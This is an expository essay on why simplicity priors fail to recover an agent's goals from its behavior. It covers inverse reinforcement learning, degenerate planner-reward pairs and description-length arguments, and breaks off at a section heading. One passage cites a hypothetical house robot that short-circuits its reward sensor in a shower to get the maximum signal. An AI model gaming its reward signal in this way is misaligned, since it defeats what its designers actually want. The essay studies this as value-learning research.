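# Simplicity priors and the non-identifiability of goals from observed behavior

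## Policies, planners, rewards and description length

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have built formal methods for inferring what people want from what they do. These methods all face the problem that any pattern of behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. When several hypotheses fit the same evidence, the usual advice is Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest. A simplicity prior formalizes this preference by giving a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer it takes to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a simplicity prior does not single out the right goal, though people still dispute how much their argument proves.

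Suppose someone exercises every morning and watches television every evening. This person may want to do both, or may want to exercise in the evening too but lack the willpower. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but a friend who wanted to help might hide the remote control only if they believed the second.

Some vocabulary makes the problem precise. A state is a situation the agent can be in, here just morning or evening, and an action is something it can do there, here exercise or television. A policy, written π, specifies what the agent does in every state: π(morning) = exercise, π(evening) = television. A reward function, written R, gives a number to each combination of state and action and stands for what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add a planner, written p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The agent's skill belongs to the planner, and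 so do its biases, its forgetfulness and its weak will. A planner and a reward function together account for the behavior when p(R) = π. At least three such planner-reward pairs fit the exerciser:

| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants both | 1 for exercise in the morning and for television in the evening, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Wants exercise, fails in the evening | 1 for exercise at any time, 0 for television | Takes the action with the higher reward in the morning; watches television in the evening whatever the rewards are |
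| Wants television, bows to duty in the morning | 1 for television at any time, 0 for exercise | Exercises in the morning whatever the rewards are; takes the action with the higher reward in the evening |

The second planner is not a serious theory of willpower, but the formalism allows it because any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. The intended planner-reward pair is the one people would judge to describe the agent's real wants and mistakes.

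A person's answer to a question about their goals is one more action in one more state, so a complete policy already contains it and asking adds no information. "I keep meaning to go for a run" may be a sincere report or what one says to a fit friend, and which it is depends on the planner. Watching for longer cannot add anything either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start.

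### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program learns a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Researchers use it when good behavior is easier to demonstrate than to define. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, a model with 360 million parameters that estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Economists had long been doing something very similar. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) gives the examples of a labor economist who recovers workers' preferences from the job offers they accept,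 and a health economist who recovers how doctors trade off risk and benefit from their treatment decisions.

Whether the inferred reward has to be the true one depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a program that only has to imitate a driver can use any reward function that yields good driving. A program needs the true reward if it has to find out what the driver wants.

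All such methods need an assumption about how wants lead to actions, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioral model. In the terms used above, choosing a behavioral model amounts to choosing the planner in advance. Once the planner is fixed, the policy provides information about the reward. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward (strictly, up to differences that don't affect the planner's output).

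The simplest assumption is that the planner is perfect. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) calls this rational-actor model the workhorse of the field. In it, people have stable reward functions, discount the future exponentially and construct optimal plans. If exercise is the only optimal action in the morning, a skipped session has probability zero under the model, so a single one rules out the hypothesis regardless of the other evidence.

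Most researchers therefore allow for noise. The standard assumption, noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is that an agent can take any action but takes better ones more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimality. If exercising in the evening has value 1 and watching television has value 0, the agent exercises on about 73 percent of evenings when β = 1 and about 95 percent when β = 3.

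*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form of Boltzmann rationality from two conditions on an agent with at least three actions: better actions get higher probability, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. Pitis intends these as conditions on how an agent should choose, so they give no evidence that people do choose this way, and the second is implausible when some options are near-copies of each other. The same assumption underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that the usual version treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, with no room for systematic bias.

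Suppose the exerciser wants to exercise in the evening, with the values above, but watches television on thirty evenings out of thirty. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the chance of this is less than one in 10^17. Lowering β to zero, which makes every evening a coin toss, raises it only to about one in a billion. A reward function on which television is the better evening activity makes the same record nearly certain, so the method leads to the conclusion that the person wants television. Noise can explain occasional lapses but not consistent ones, and people often lapse consistently. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) makes this point and lists false beliefs and poor planning among the ways people depart from optimal behavior.

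Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) show that inferring an agent's rewards depends heavily on knowing how it plans. In one example, a short-sighted agent on a grid sees no more than four steps ahead, so it walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one. When the program knew the agent's bias, its performance varied from one bias to another, but across the paper's tests these differences were much smaller than the loss from assuming the wrong planner. Irrationality does not itself prevent the inference, and a known bias can even help it.

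Theoretical results are mixed on how much error the standard assumption can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the perfect planner tolerates no misspecification, whereas the noisy planner tolerates many kinds. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the planner from behavior too would avoid having to guess it, but this raises the problem of identifiability.

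### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of observable data. A coin's bias is identifiable, so enough tosses will distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, though it takes around a million. But if two reward functions lead to the same distribution of observable data, Kang points out, no method that relies on those data alone can distinguish them, however much data there is. Since a reward function determines a policy, Rawat and Rust ask whether this map can be inverted to recover a unique reward function.

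Even when the planner is known, a policy generally doesn't determine the reward function, because the reward function has more free numbers. With two states and two actions, a noisy policy has two, the probabilities of exercising in the morning and in the evening, while a reward function has four. Adding 5 to the reward of both evening activities, for example, doesn't change the choice between them (the general version of this is called reward shaping). Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann, following Amin and Singh, note that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's preference ordering. More varied observation can remove another part of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a noisily rational agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward up to a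 constant.

The ambiguity is worse when the planner is unknown. Suppose the exerciser stays in a hotel without a television and spends the evening reading a novel. On the first reading, the person also likes novels. On the second, the person has again failed to exercise. Both planner-reward pairs can be extended to fit each new observation, and there is no guarantee that any observation will ever rule one of them out.

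*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early blog post on the problem, uses the example of a simple agent whose whole program is known. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, when it goes back to the first. The post gives three natural reward functions for this agent. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch interferes with it. It may want the second button pressed, in which case the switch corrects it. Or it may want whichever button the switch currently calls for. Because the whole program is already known, observing more of the agent's behavior would not help to choose among the three.

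### Description length and the simplicity prior

If we cannot choose between planner-reward pairs by observing behavior, perhaps we can choose by simplicity. The standard measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. For an object x and a programming language L, K_L(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that outputs a description of x. The simplicity prior weights each hypothesis by 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves its starting probability. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. For a planner-reward pair, K is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

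A simplicity prior works well for ordinary prediction. Suppose an observer has seen the exerciser train on thirty mornings and asks about the next ten. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible continuations, all consistent with the record, and in half of them the person stays in bed on the thirty-first morning. An observer who gives them equal weight has learned nothing from the record. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method of inference beats any other on average without an assumption about which hypotheses are likelier. The simplicity prior supplies that assumption by giving shorter programs more weight. "Exercise every morning" has a short program, while "Exercise every morning except the thirty-first" needs the same program plus an exception clause and the number 31. If those add ten bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The observer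 therefore expects exercise, and if the person stays in bed, the short hypothesis is refuted and a longer one replaces it.

Description length depends on the language. But a program in one language can include an interpreter for another, and the interpreter has a fixed length c, whatever it runs. K in the first language is therefore at most K in the second plus c. The same holds in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. However, this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a rigged language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, but concede that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

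The choice of description language hardly matters for predicting what a person will do on the thirty-first morning. A contrived language might give the shorter program to the hypothesis that this morning is an exception, but observing the person that morning corrects the mistake. In general, a fixed advantage of c bits matters less as evidence accumulates, provided the competing hypotheses make different predictions. Planner-reward pairs for the same policy make identical predictions, so evidence never overrides the prior. Only simplicity can favor one pair over another, and the choice of language matters as much after many observations as it did before any.

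Philosophers disagree about whether a preference for simplicity is justified even in its usual role. Daniel Herrmann has used learning theory to argue that algorithms that look for short hypotheses don't justify preferring simple ones, since equally efficient algorithms could favor the most complex. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his analysis omits the features that rule out such "anti-Occam" algorithms, though they too defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for learning and not as proof that the world is simple. A pragmatic defense suits predictions, which later experience can check. It is less clear what it would mean for a choice of planner-reward pair to work well in practice when the pairs all give the same predictions about everything the agent will ever do.

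### Action rules and outcome goals

The exerciser's policy consists of two action rules, which are to exercise in the morning and to watch television in the evening. An action rule is a disposition to act a certain way in a given kind of situation, regardless of the outcome. An outcome goal is a target state of the world, such as a resting heart rate below sixty, to be reached by whatever actions achieve it. On most mornings the rule and the goal lead to the same workout, but they can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If a pill lowered the heart rate just as well, someone with only the outcome goal would have no reason left to exercise, while someone with only the rule would continue.

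A reward function can express either. It can reward the act of exercising, or it can reward states in which the heart is healthy and leave the choice of means to the planner. The second use is much of the appeal of reward functions, because a short one can replace a very long policy. Rawat and Rust quote the founding paper of inverse reinforcement learning, by Ng and Russell, as saying that a reward function often gives a much more parsimonious description of behavior. In chess the reward takes three numbers, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a list of good moves for every position would be astronomically long. This saves many bits, but producing moves from the reward also requires the rules of the game and a search method, which take bits to describe. For a person with two habits, a policy that lists them as rules is probably shorter than a reward function and a planner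 together.

One question is whether an observer can use simplicity to recover a goal from behavior. The observer hopes that the shortest planner-reward pair is also the intended one. The main threat to this approach is degenerate pairs, which reproduce the policy by placing all the information in either the planner or the reward. Another question is whether simplicity would lead the agent itself to replace its rules with an outcome goal. The agent may come to see its many rules as special cases of something simpler and broader, a process that the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization.

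## Why the shortest planner-reward pairs include degenerate ones

### Any reward function fits any policy

The exerciser's routine has far more than three readings, because every reward function, however strange, has some planner that turns it into exactly this routine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose someone claims that the exerciser really wants television in the morning and exercise in the evening, the reverse of what they do every day. No observation can refute this, because the person making the claim can always add that the exerciser's wants don't influence their actions.

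The other half of the theorem holds the planner fixed and varies the reward. For any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observing π therefore rules out only planners that cannot produce it, such as one that watches television all day regardless of the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further premise. The missing premise also shows up in the probabilities. To judge a reward function by behavior, an observer needs the probability of π given R, which is a sum over planners:

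P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

The observer cannot compute this sum without P(p), a starting probability for each planner. P(p) cannot be determined from behavior, though a simplicity prior might provide it.

Not knowing R would matter less if some cautious course of action did reasonably well under every reward function. Suppose a helper acts on the person's behalf and follows a policy σ. Let V(σ, R) be the total reward the helper can expect under R, and V*(R) the most that any policy could expect. The helper's regret is the difference:

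Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a lower bound on this quantity. For any policy σ,

max Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(σ′, R),

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions and the one on the right over all reward functions and all policies σ′. So whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. By Theorem 1 that reward function fits the person's behavior under some planner, so even perfect knowledge of the behavior does not exclude it.

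The bound comes from a related problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum signal. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the signal for cakes is the faulty one. If any kind of corruption is possible, the signal carries no information about the true reward. Similarly, the exerciser's behavior depends on reward through an unknown planner, just as the robot's signal depends on the true reward through an unknown corruption.

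Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. In their setting rewards belong to states and lie between 0 and 1, so the mirror image of R is 1 − R. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early draft of their paper, write out a version for rewards between −1 and 1, where the mirror image is −R. Following σ earns exactly opposite totals under R and −R, so when the two regrets are added, the helper's own earnings cancel:

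Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The right-hand side does not depend on σ. Since V*(−R) is minus the lowest total any policy can earn under R, the right-hand side equals the gap between the best and worst totals under R, which is the largest regret any policy can have under R. The two regrets add up to this gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

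The exerciser's day shows that the factor of one half cannot be improved in general. With rewards between −1 and 1 and two decisions to make, a helper with a fixed plan loses 4, the most any policy can lose, if the person wanted the opposite both times. A helper that tosses a coin for each decision never loses more than 2 on average. Acting at random therefore gives the best protection against the worst case, but it does little to help the person.

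A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference objected that the theorem was not new and advised them to emphasize simplicity instead. The published paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The bound covers only the worst case, so an observer with some reason to think the damaging reward function unlikely can do better. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since it allows every possible form of corruption.

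One way around Theorem 1 is to use more information than behavior. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behavior alone leaves the reward undetermined, and train a program on examples of behavior for which the reward is already known. The program learns to infer rewards directly from behavior, so nobody has to specify a planner. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method's guarantee requires that new behavior come from the same distribution as the training examples, and somebody has to know the rewards in those examples. To use the method on the exerciser, we would already need examples of similar people whose real wants are known.

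### Degenerate and negated pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner-reward pair (p, R) compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, they construct three compatible pairs that no one would accept as a general account of human motivation.

One degenerate pair is (p_π, 0), where p_π is the indifferent planner, which outputs π for every reward function, and 0 is the reward function that gives zero to everything. On this reading, the exerciser wants nothing and simply acts this way. The planner contains all the information about the behavior.

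The pair (p_g, R_π) moves all of it into the reward. The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward in the current state, with no thought for later. The action reward R_π pays 1 for doing what the policy does anyway and 0 for anything else:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

One degenerate pair combines a greedy planner with a reward function that, in each state, rewards only the action the observed policy takes, so the planner always chooses that action. This planner can reproduce even a chess grandmaster's play without looking ahead, because the reward function already encodes the moves the grandmaster used foresight to choose and rewards each one immediately.

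Negating both parts of (p_g, R_π) gives (−p_g, −R_π). The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. This pair describes a person who always does what they hate most.

"Degenerate" describes how these pairs are built, and such a pair can still be true of a particular person. Under (p_g, R_π), the exerciser wants both exercise in the morning and television in the evening, as some people do. But the same construction fits the behavior of someone whose willpower fails every evening, or of anyone else, equally well. None of these pairs describes a person who only sometimes makes mistakes. Regret is zero in every state for (p_π, 0), because the reward is always zero, and for (p_g, R_π), because the person always gets the maximum. Under (−p_g, −R_π), the person loses 1 at every step. In a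 2020 talk, Armstrong described these explanations as the theories that humans are fully rational, that they are fully anti-rational, and that they have flat preferences.

The minus signs in the anti-greedy pair work for any other pair too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is the intended pair, then (−p, −R) is also compatible with π, because the two sign changes cancel:

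−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose the intended pair for the exerciser is the one in which they want to exercise in both the morning and the evening but fail to in the evening. The negated pair reverses this preference, making exercise worth −1 and television 0. The person then picks the worse activity every morning and watches television every evening out of a habit that happens to suit them. Unlike the degenerate pairs, the negated pair keeps all the structure of the intended one, including the separation between the morning, when the person responds to their wants, and the evening, when they don't.

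### What a helper would do with each pair

These pairs all predict the same behavior, but the choice among them matters because a program built to maximize one set of preferences may behave very differently from a program built to maximize another. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with a theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever distinguish that theory from general relativity, but a physicist can use either one and make the same predictions.

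The exerciser's day has two steps, and the morning choice does not affect what is possible in the evening. Suppose exercise is really worth 1 at either step and television 0. The best possible day earns 2. The person exercises in the morning and watches television in the evening, so they earn 1 and have a regret of 1. Now suppose a helper that plans perfectly takes over the schedule, using the reward function from one of the pairs. The last column shows the reward from the helper's schedule, measured by what the person really wants.

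| Pair the helper accepts | Reward the helper maximizes | Day it plans | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 1 for exercise, 0 for television | Exercise, then exercise | 2 |
| Greedy planner, action reward | 1 for each choice the person would have made | Exercise, then television | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative action reward | −1 for each choice the person would have made | Television, then exercise | 1 |
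| Negated intended pair | −1 for exercise, 0 for television | Television, then television | 0 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 for everything | Any of the four possible days | 0, 1 or 2 |

The helper with the action reward copies the person, including the lapse, so it doesn't help. The helper with the negative action reward reverses both choices, which corrects the evening but spoils the morning. Its score of 1 is specific to this example. For someone who already exercised twice a day, it would earn 0, while the helper with the action reward would earn 2. Maximizing the negated intended reward gives the worst possible day. A helper with zero reward values every day equally, and if it chose at random it would earn 1 on average.

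Less artificial pairs can differ just as much. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a helper that sees someone drink coffee every day and concludes, perhaps correctly, that they would rather not need it. The helper has classified a regular behavior as a mistake. It could equally classify not taking heroin as a mistake, because the person would show every sign of wanting heroin once they had tried it. Both conclusions fit the observed behavior if the helper can choose any model of human error.

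### Why degenerate pairs are short

A preference for simplicity may not exclude degenerate pairs, because they need no exception clauses to lengthen their programs. The claim that an exerciser hates everything they do seems contrived, much like the hypothesis that they will stay in bed on the thirty-first morning, but only the second needs such a clause.

Any program that outputs a compatible planner and reward function becomes a program for the policy π if we add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that program. For example, a program for the action reward takes a state and an action, runs the policy program on the state, and returns 1 if the output matches the action and 0 otherwise.

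Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, that turning a pair into a policy adds at most 100 bits, and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair also adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the shortest pair.

Degenerate pairs are among the shortest even when a short goal can replace a very long list of chess moves, because the shortest program for a policy can use the same shortcut. If the most compact way to generate a player's moves is to search for a win, the shortest policy program will do that. A degenerate pair puts this whole program, including the goal and the search, inside either the planner or the reward. It therefore gets the full saving from the goal without presenting that goal as what the player wants.

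To make this argument exact, Armstrong and Mindermann break it into six basic operations:

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the action reward R_π |

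Each should be short to write in any ordinary programming language. The most demanding ingredient is the greedy planner in f₂, which needs a loop over the available actions and a comparison with the best one found so far. Chaining the operations gives four composite ones, where the symbol ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first:

- F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃ turns any compatible pair into (p_π, 0).
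- F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ turns it into (p_g, R_π).
- F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ turns it into (−p_g, −R_π).
- F₄ = f₄ turns it into its own negation.

For example, F₁ applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, builds the indifferent planner for that policy, and pairs that planner with the zero reward. The first step discards the original division into planner and reward.

A standard fact about description length now limits how much these conversions can cost. As *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives it, the complexity of a computation's output is at most the complexity of its input plus that of the program, plus a constant. The four composite operations are fixed programs, so the most they can add to a pair's length does not depend on whose behavior the pair describes. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language L c-reasonable if none of the four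 ever adds more than c bits:

K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every i from 1 to 4.

Any general-purpose language satisfies this condition for some c, so the condition is restrictive only when c is small. Requiring a small c excludes the rigged language in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair. In that language, F₁ turns a one-symbol pair into one that requires an enormous program, so c would have to be enormous too. Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that c seem intuitively low enough.

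If L is c-reasonable, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with π (Proposition 7).

1. Let m be the length of the shortest compatible pair, whichever pair that is.
2. Apply F₁ to it. The result is (p_π, 0), and since L is c-reasonable, its length is at most m + c.
3. But (p_π, 0) is itself compatible with π, so its length is at least m.
4. The length of (p_π, 0) therefore lies between m and m + c. Using F₂ and F₃ in place of F₁ proves the same for the other two pairs.

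Under Proposition 8, the intended pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. This is because applying F₄ to either pair gives the other, and each application adds at most c bits.

Some pairs besides the three degenerate ones are also short. The indifferent planner p_π can be paired with any reward function R and remain compatible with π, and the pair (p_π, R) is roughly as long as the policy program plus R. If "gives 1 for television at any time" takes twenty bits to write, then the explanation that a person wants only television and acts without regard to it is about twenty bits longer than the explanation that they want nothing. For a given policy, the length of the pair depends on how simple the reward function is, not on how well it fits the behavior.

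Two pairs that are close in length can still differ greatly in probability. Under a simplicity prior, a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one, and a hundred-bit difference means odds of about 10^30 to one. So c has to be small in absolute terms, not just relative to a million-bit policy. The same reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft complained that the constant in its theorems could be large and had no stated upper bound. The published version reorganizes the proof around c-reasonable languages but also gives no numerical value for c.

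The proposition about negation is better supported, since inserting two minus signs ought to take very few bits. A difference of a few bits would still be useful if it always favored the intended pair, but there is no reason to expect that, because the advantage depends on notation, which has nothing to do with what the person wants. A language whose built-in search looks for the highest number may favor one pair, and a language whose search looks for the lowest may favor the other.

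### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long a program takes to run, and one of the degenerate pairs is slow. To choose an action, the greedy planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the whole policy program again. With 1,024 possible actions, it runs the program 1,024 times to find the action that a single run would return. A measure that penalized slow programs might therefore exclude this pair.

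Some complexity measures fix a time limit in advance, whereas Leonid Levin's Kt, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, takes account of description length and running time together. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the time adds one bit, and the 1,024 repetitions add only about ten. A harsher measure, KT, adds the running time itself. If the policy program takes a million steps, the repetitions add about a billion to the pair's KT score.

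In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that neither measure removes the problem (Proposition 10). The pair (p_π, 0) is unaffected because the indifferent planner does not use the reward function. It runs the policy program once, so it takes about as long as the policy itself.

The argument also works for the greedy pair if planners can read a reward function's source code, rather than only query the reward of particular actions. The code for the action reward consists of a policy program inside a wrapper that compares its output with a given action. A modified greedy planner first checks whether the code has this form. If it does, the planner extracts the policy program, runs it once and outputs the result; otherwise, it compares the actions in the usual way. This planner gives the same output as the ordinary greedy planner for every reward function, and with the action reward it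 takes only slightly longer to run than the policy alone. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and the part about the greedy and anti-greedy pairs depends on letting planners read code. However, the result for (p_π, 0) doesn't need that assumption, and one short degenerate pair is enough to create a problem for a simplicity prior.

Limiting the complexity of only one component fails for a simpler reason. Even a strict limit on the reward function allows the zero reward, which is about as simple as a reward function can be, and even a strict limit on the planner allows the greedy planner. In either case, the unrestricted component can encode the entire policy.

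Requiring the planner and the reward function to be of comparable complexity would rule out all three standard degenerate pairs, since each has one trivial component, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it would still allow a combination of two of them. Such a pair splits the states into two groups by some simple rule, then uses the indifferent planner and zero reward in one group and the greedy planner and action reward in the other. For the exerciser, the split could be between morning and evening. In the morning the person wants to exercise and does, while in the evening they have no preferences and watch television only because the planner outputs that action. The planner and the reward each encode part of the policy, in proportions that depend on the split. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this may not be the shortest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no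 reason to expect the intended pair to be shorter. They add that most proposals of this kind they have heard come from a wish to escape the result rather than from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from these cases that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, though their proofs cover only particular measures. In machine learning, the practical counterpart of a simplicity prior is regularization, a family of methods that penalize complicated models during training. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing a repost of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularization. Shah still takes it as suggestive evidence that regularization would fail too. The caution about extending the proof seems right, because a trained network does not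 search over all programs, and how easily it can represent an indifferent planner or an action reward depends on its architecture and training.

### What the proof leaves open

Propositions 7 and 8 do not establish that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. The proof of Proposition 7 starts from the shortest compatible pair without identifying it, so that pair could be the intended one, with the degenerate pairs up to c bits longer. If c were ten and all three degenerate pairs were ten bits longer, a simplicity prior would favor the intended pair over each of them by about a thousand to one. Occam's razor would then pick the right pair from these four, even though every assumption of the proposition held.

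Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favors the wrong pair also depends on their Conjecture 9. It states that for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable compatible pair is not close to the minimum among compatible pairs. If the conjecture is true, the prior can favor degenerate pairs overwhelmingly. Suppose the intended pair is 100 bits longer than the shortest one and c is ten. Each degenerate pair is then at least 90 bits shorter than the intended pair, so the prior favors it by more than 10^27 to one.

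The exerciser example is too simple to show whether such a gap exists. The exerciser's policy consists of two choices and takes two bits to write down, so describing any planner takes far more bits than everything else. The conjecture concerns whole human policies, with their varied and systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments about how much information it takes to describe those mistakes.

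Armstrong and Mindermann's early draft included a theorem that the intended pair is longer, but the theorem assumed most of its conclusion. It assumed that, even given the policy, describing how much immediate reward the person gives up in each state takes many extra bits. The reviewer who had asked about the constant called this a strong assumption without justification, though they expected the central claim to hold and raised their score after reading the reply. In the published paper, the claim is a conjecture. A proof would need a formal account of the human judgments that make a pair reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that anyone who had such an account would probably have solved the original problem already, since an algorithm could then search for the pair that best fits those judgments.

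## Whether the intended pair could still be the shortest

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

If Conjecture 9 is false, the intended pair might itself be the shortest. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo based a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann on what he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

Every degenerate pair contains a program for the policy. Under the hypothesis, the shortest such program applies the intended planner to the intended reward function, so a degenerate pair contains both of them plus a wrapper. For the exerciser, a degenerate pair would amount to "this person wants nothing, and does whatever someone who wanted to exercise but lacked willpower in the evening would do." A search that tried programs in order of length would reach the intended pair first. Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis.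 He claims only that the proofs are consistent with it and that the qualitative arguments for Conjecture 9 are weak.

One of those arguments is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, a bias called anchoring. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable pair has to quantify this effect, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine and how it differs between individuals. Kokotajlo accepts that the intended pair is complicated but argues that the policy is too, because it already includes what each person would bid after seeing each number. The conjecture requires the intended pair to be longer than the shortest way of generating the policy, and a long list of biases doesn't establish that.

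A second argument is that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks, because people's judgments of rationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles where many people's answers violate the standard theory of rational choice. Subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one pair therefore adds information about whoever is judging. Kokotajlo replies that more information does not mean more complexity. Any one way of generating an object contains more information than the object, since there are other ways to generate it. For example, the phrase "a thousand nines" contains information about English spelling, yet it is much shorter than the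 number written out in digits.

Kokotajlo is right about description length, but the variation in judgment is a separate problem for his hypothesis. If Americans and Indians would endorse different pairs for the same person, only one can be the shortest, so the hypothesis would be true of one culture's judgments and false of the other's.

Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that extracts wants from behavior, and they treat this as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo answers that physicists haven't finished their work either, and that they don't proceed by testing every possible theory in order of length. The failure is also weak evidence because a short procedure could exist even if nobody could discover it or run it long enough to get its output.

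Kokotajlo also gives a case in which simplicity seems to track what people really want. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and ineffectively. One explanation is that they do care, but this requires a special excuse for each of these facts. A much shorter one is that they want their peers, and themselves, to believe they care. Many people would conclude that the shorter explanation is true, using something like Occam's razor to infer a preference.

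### The parallel with physics

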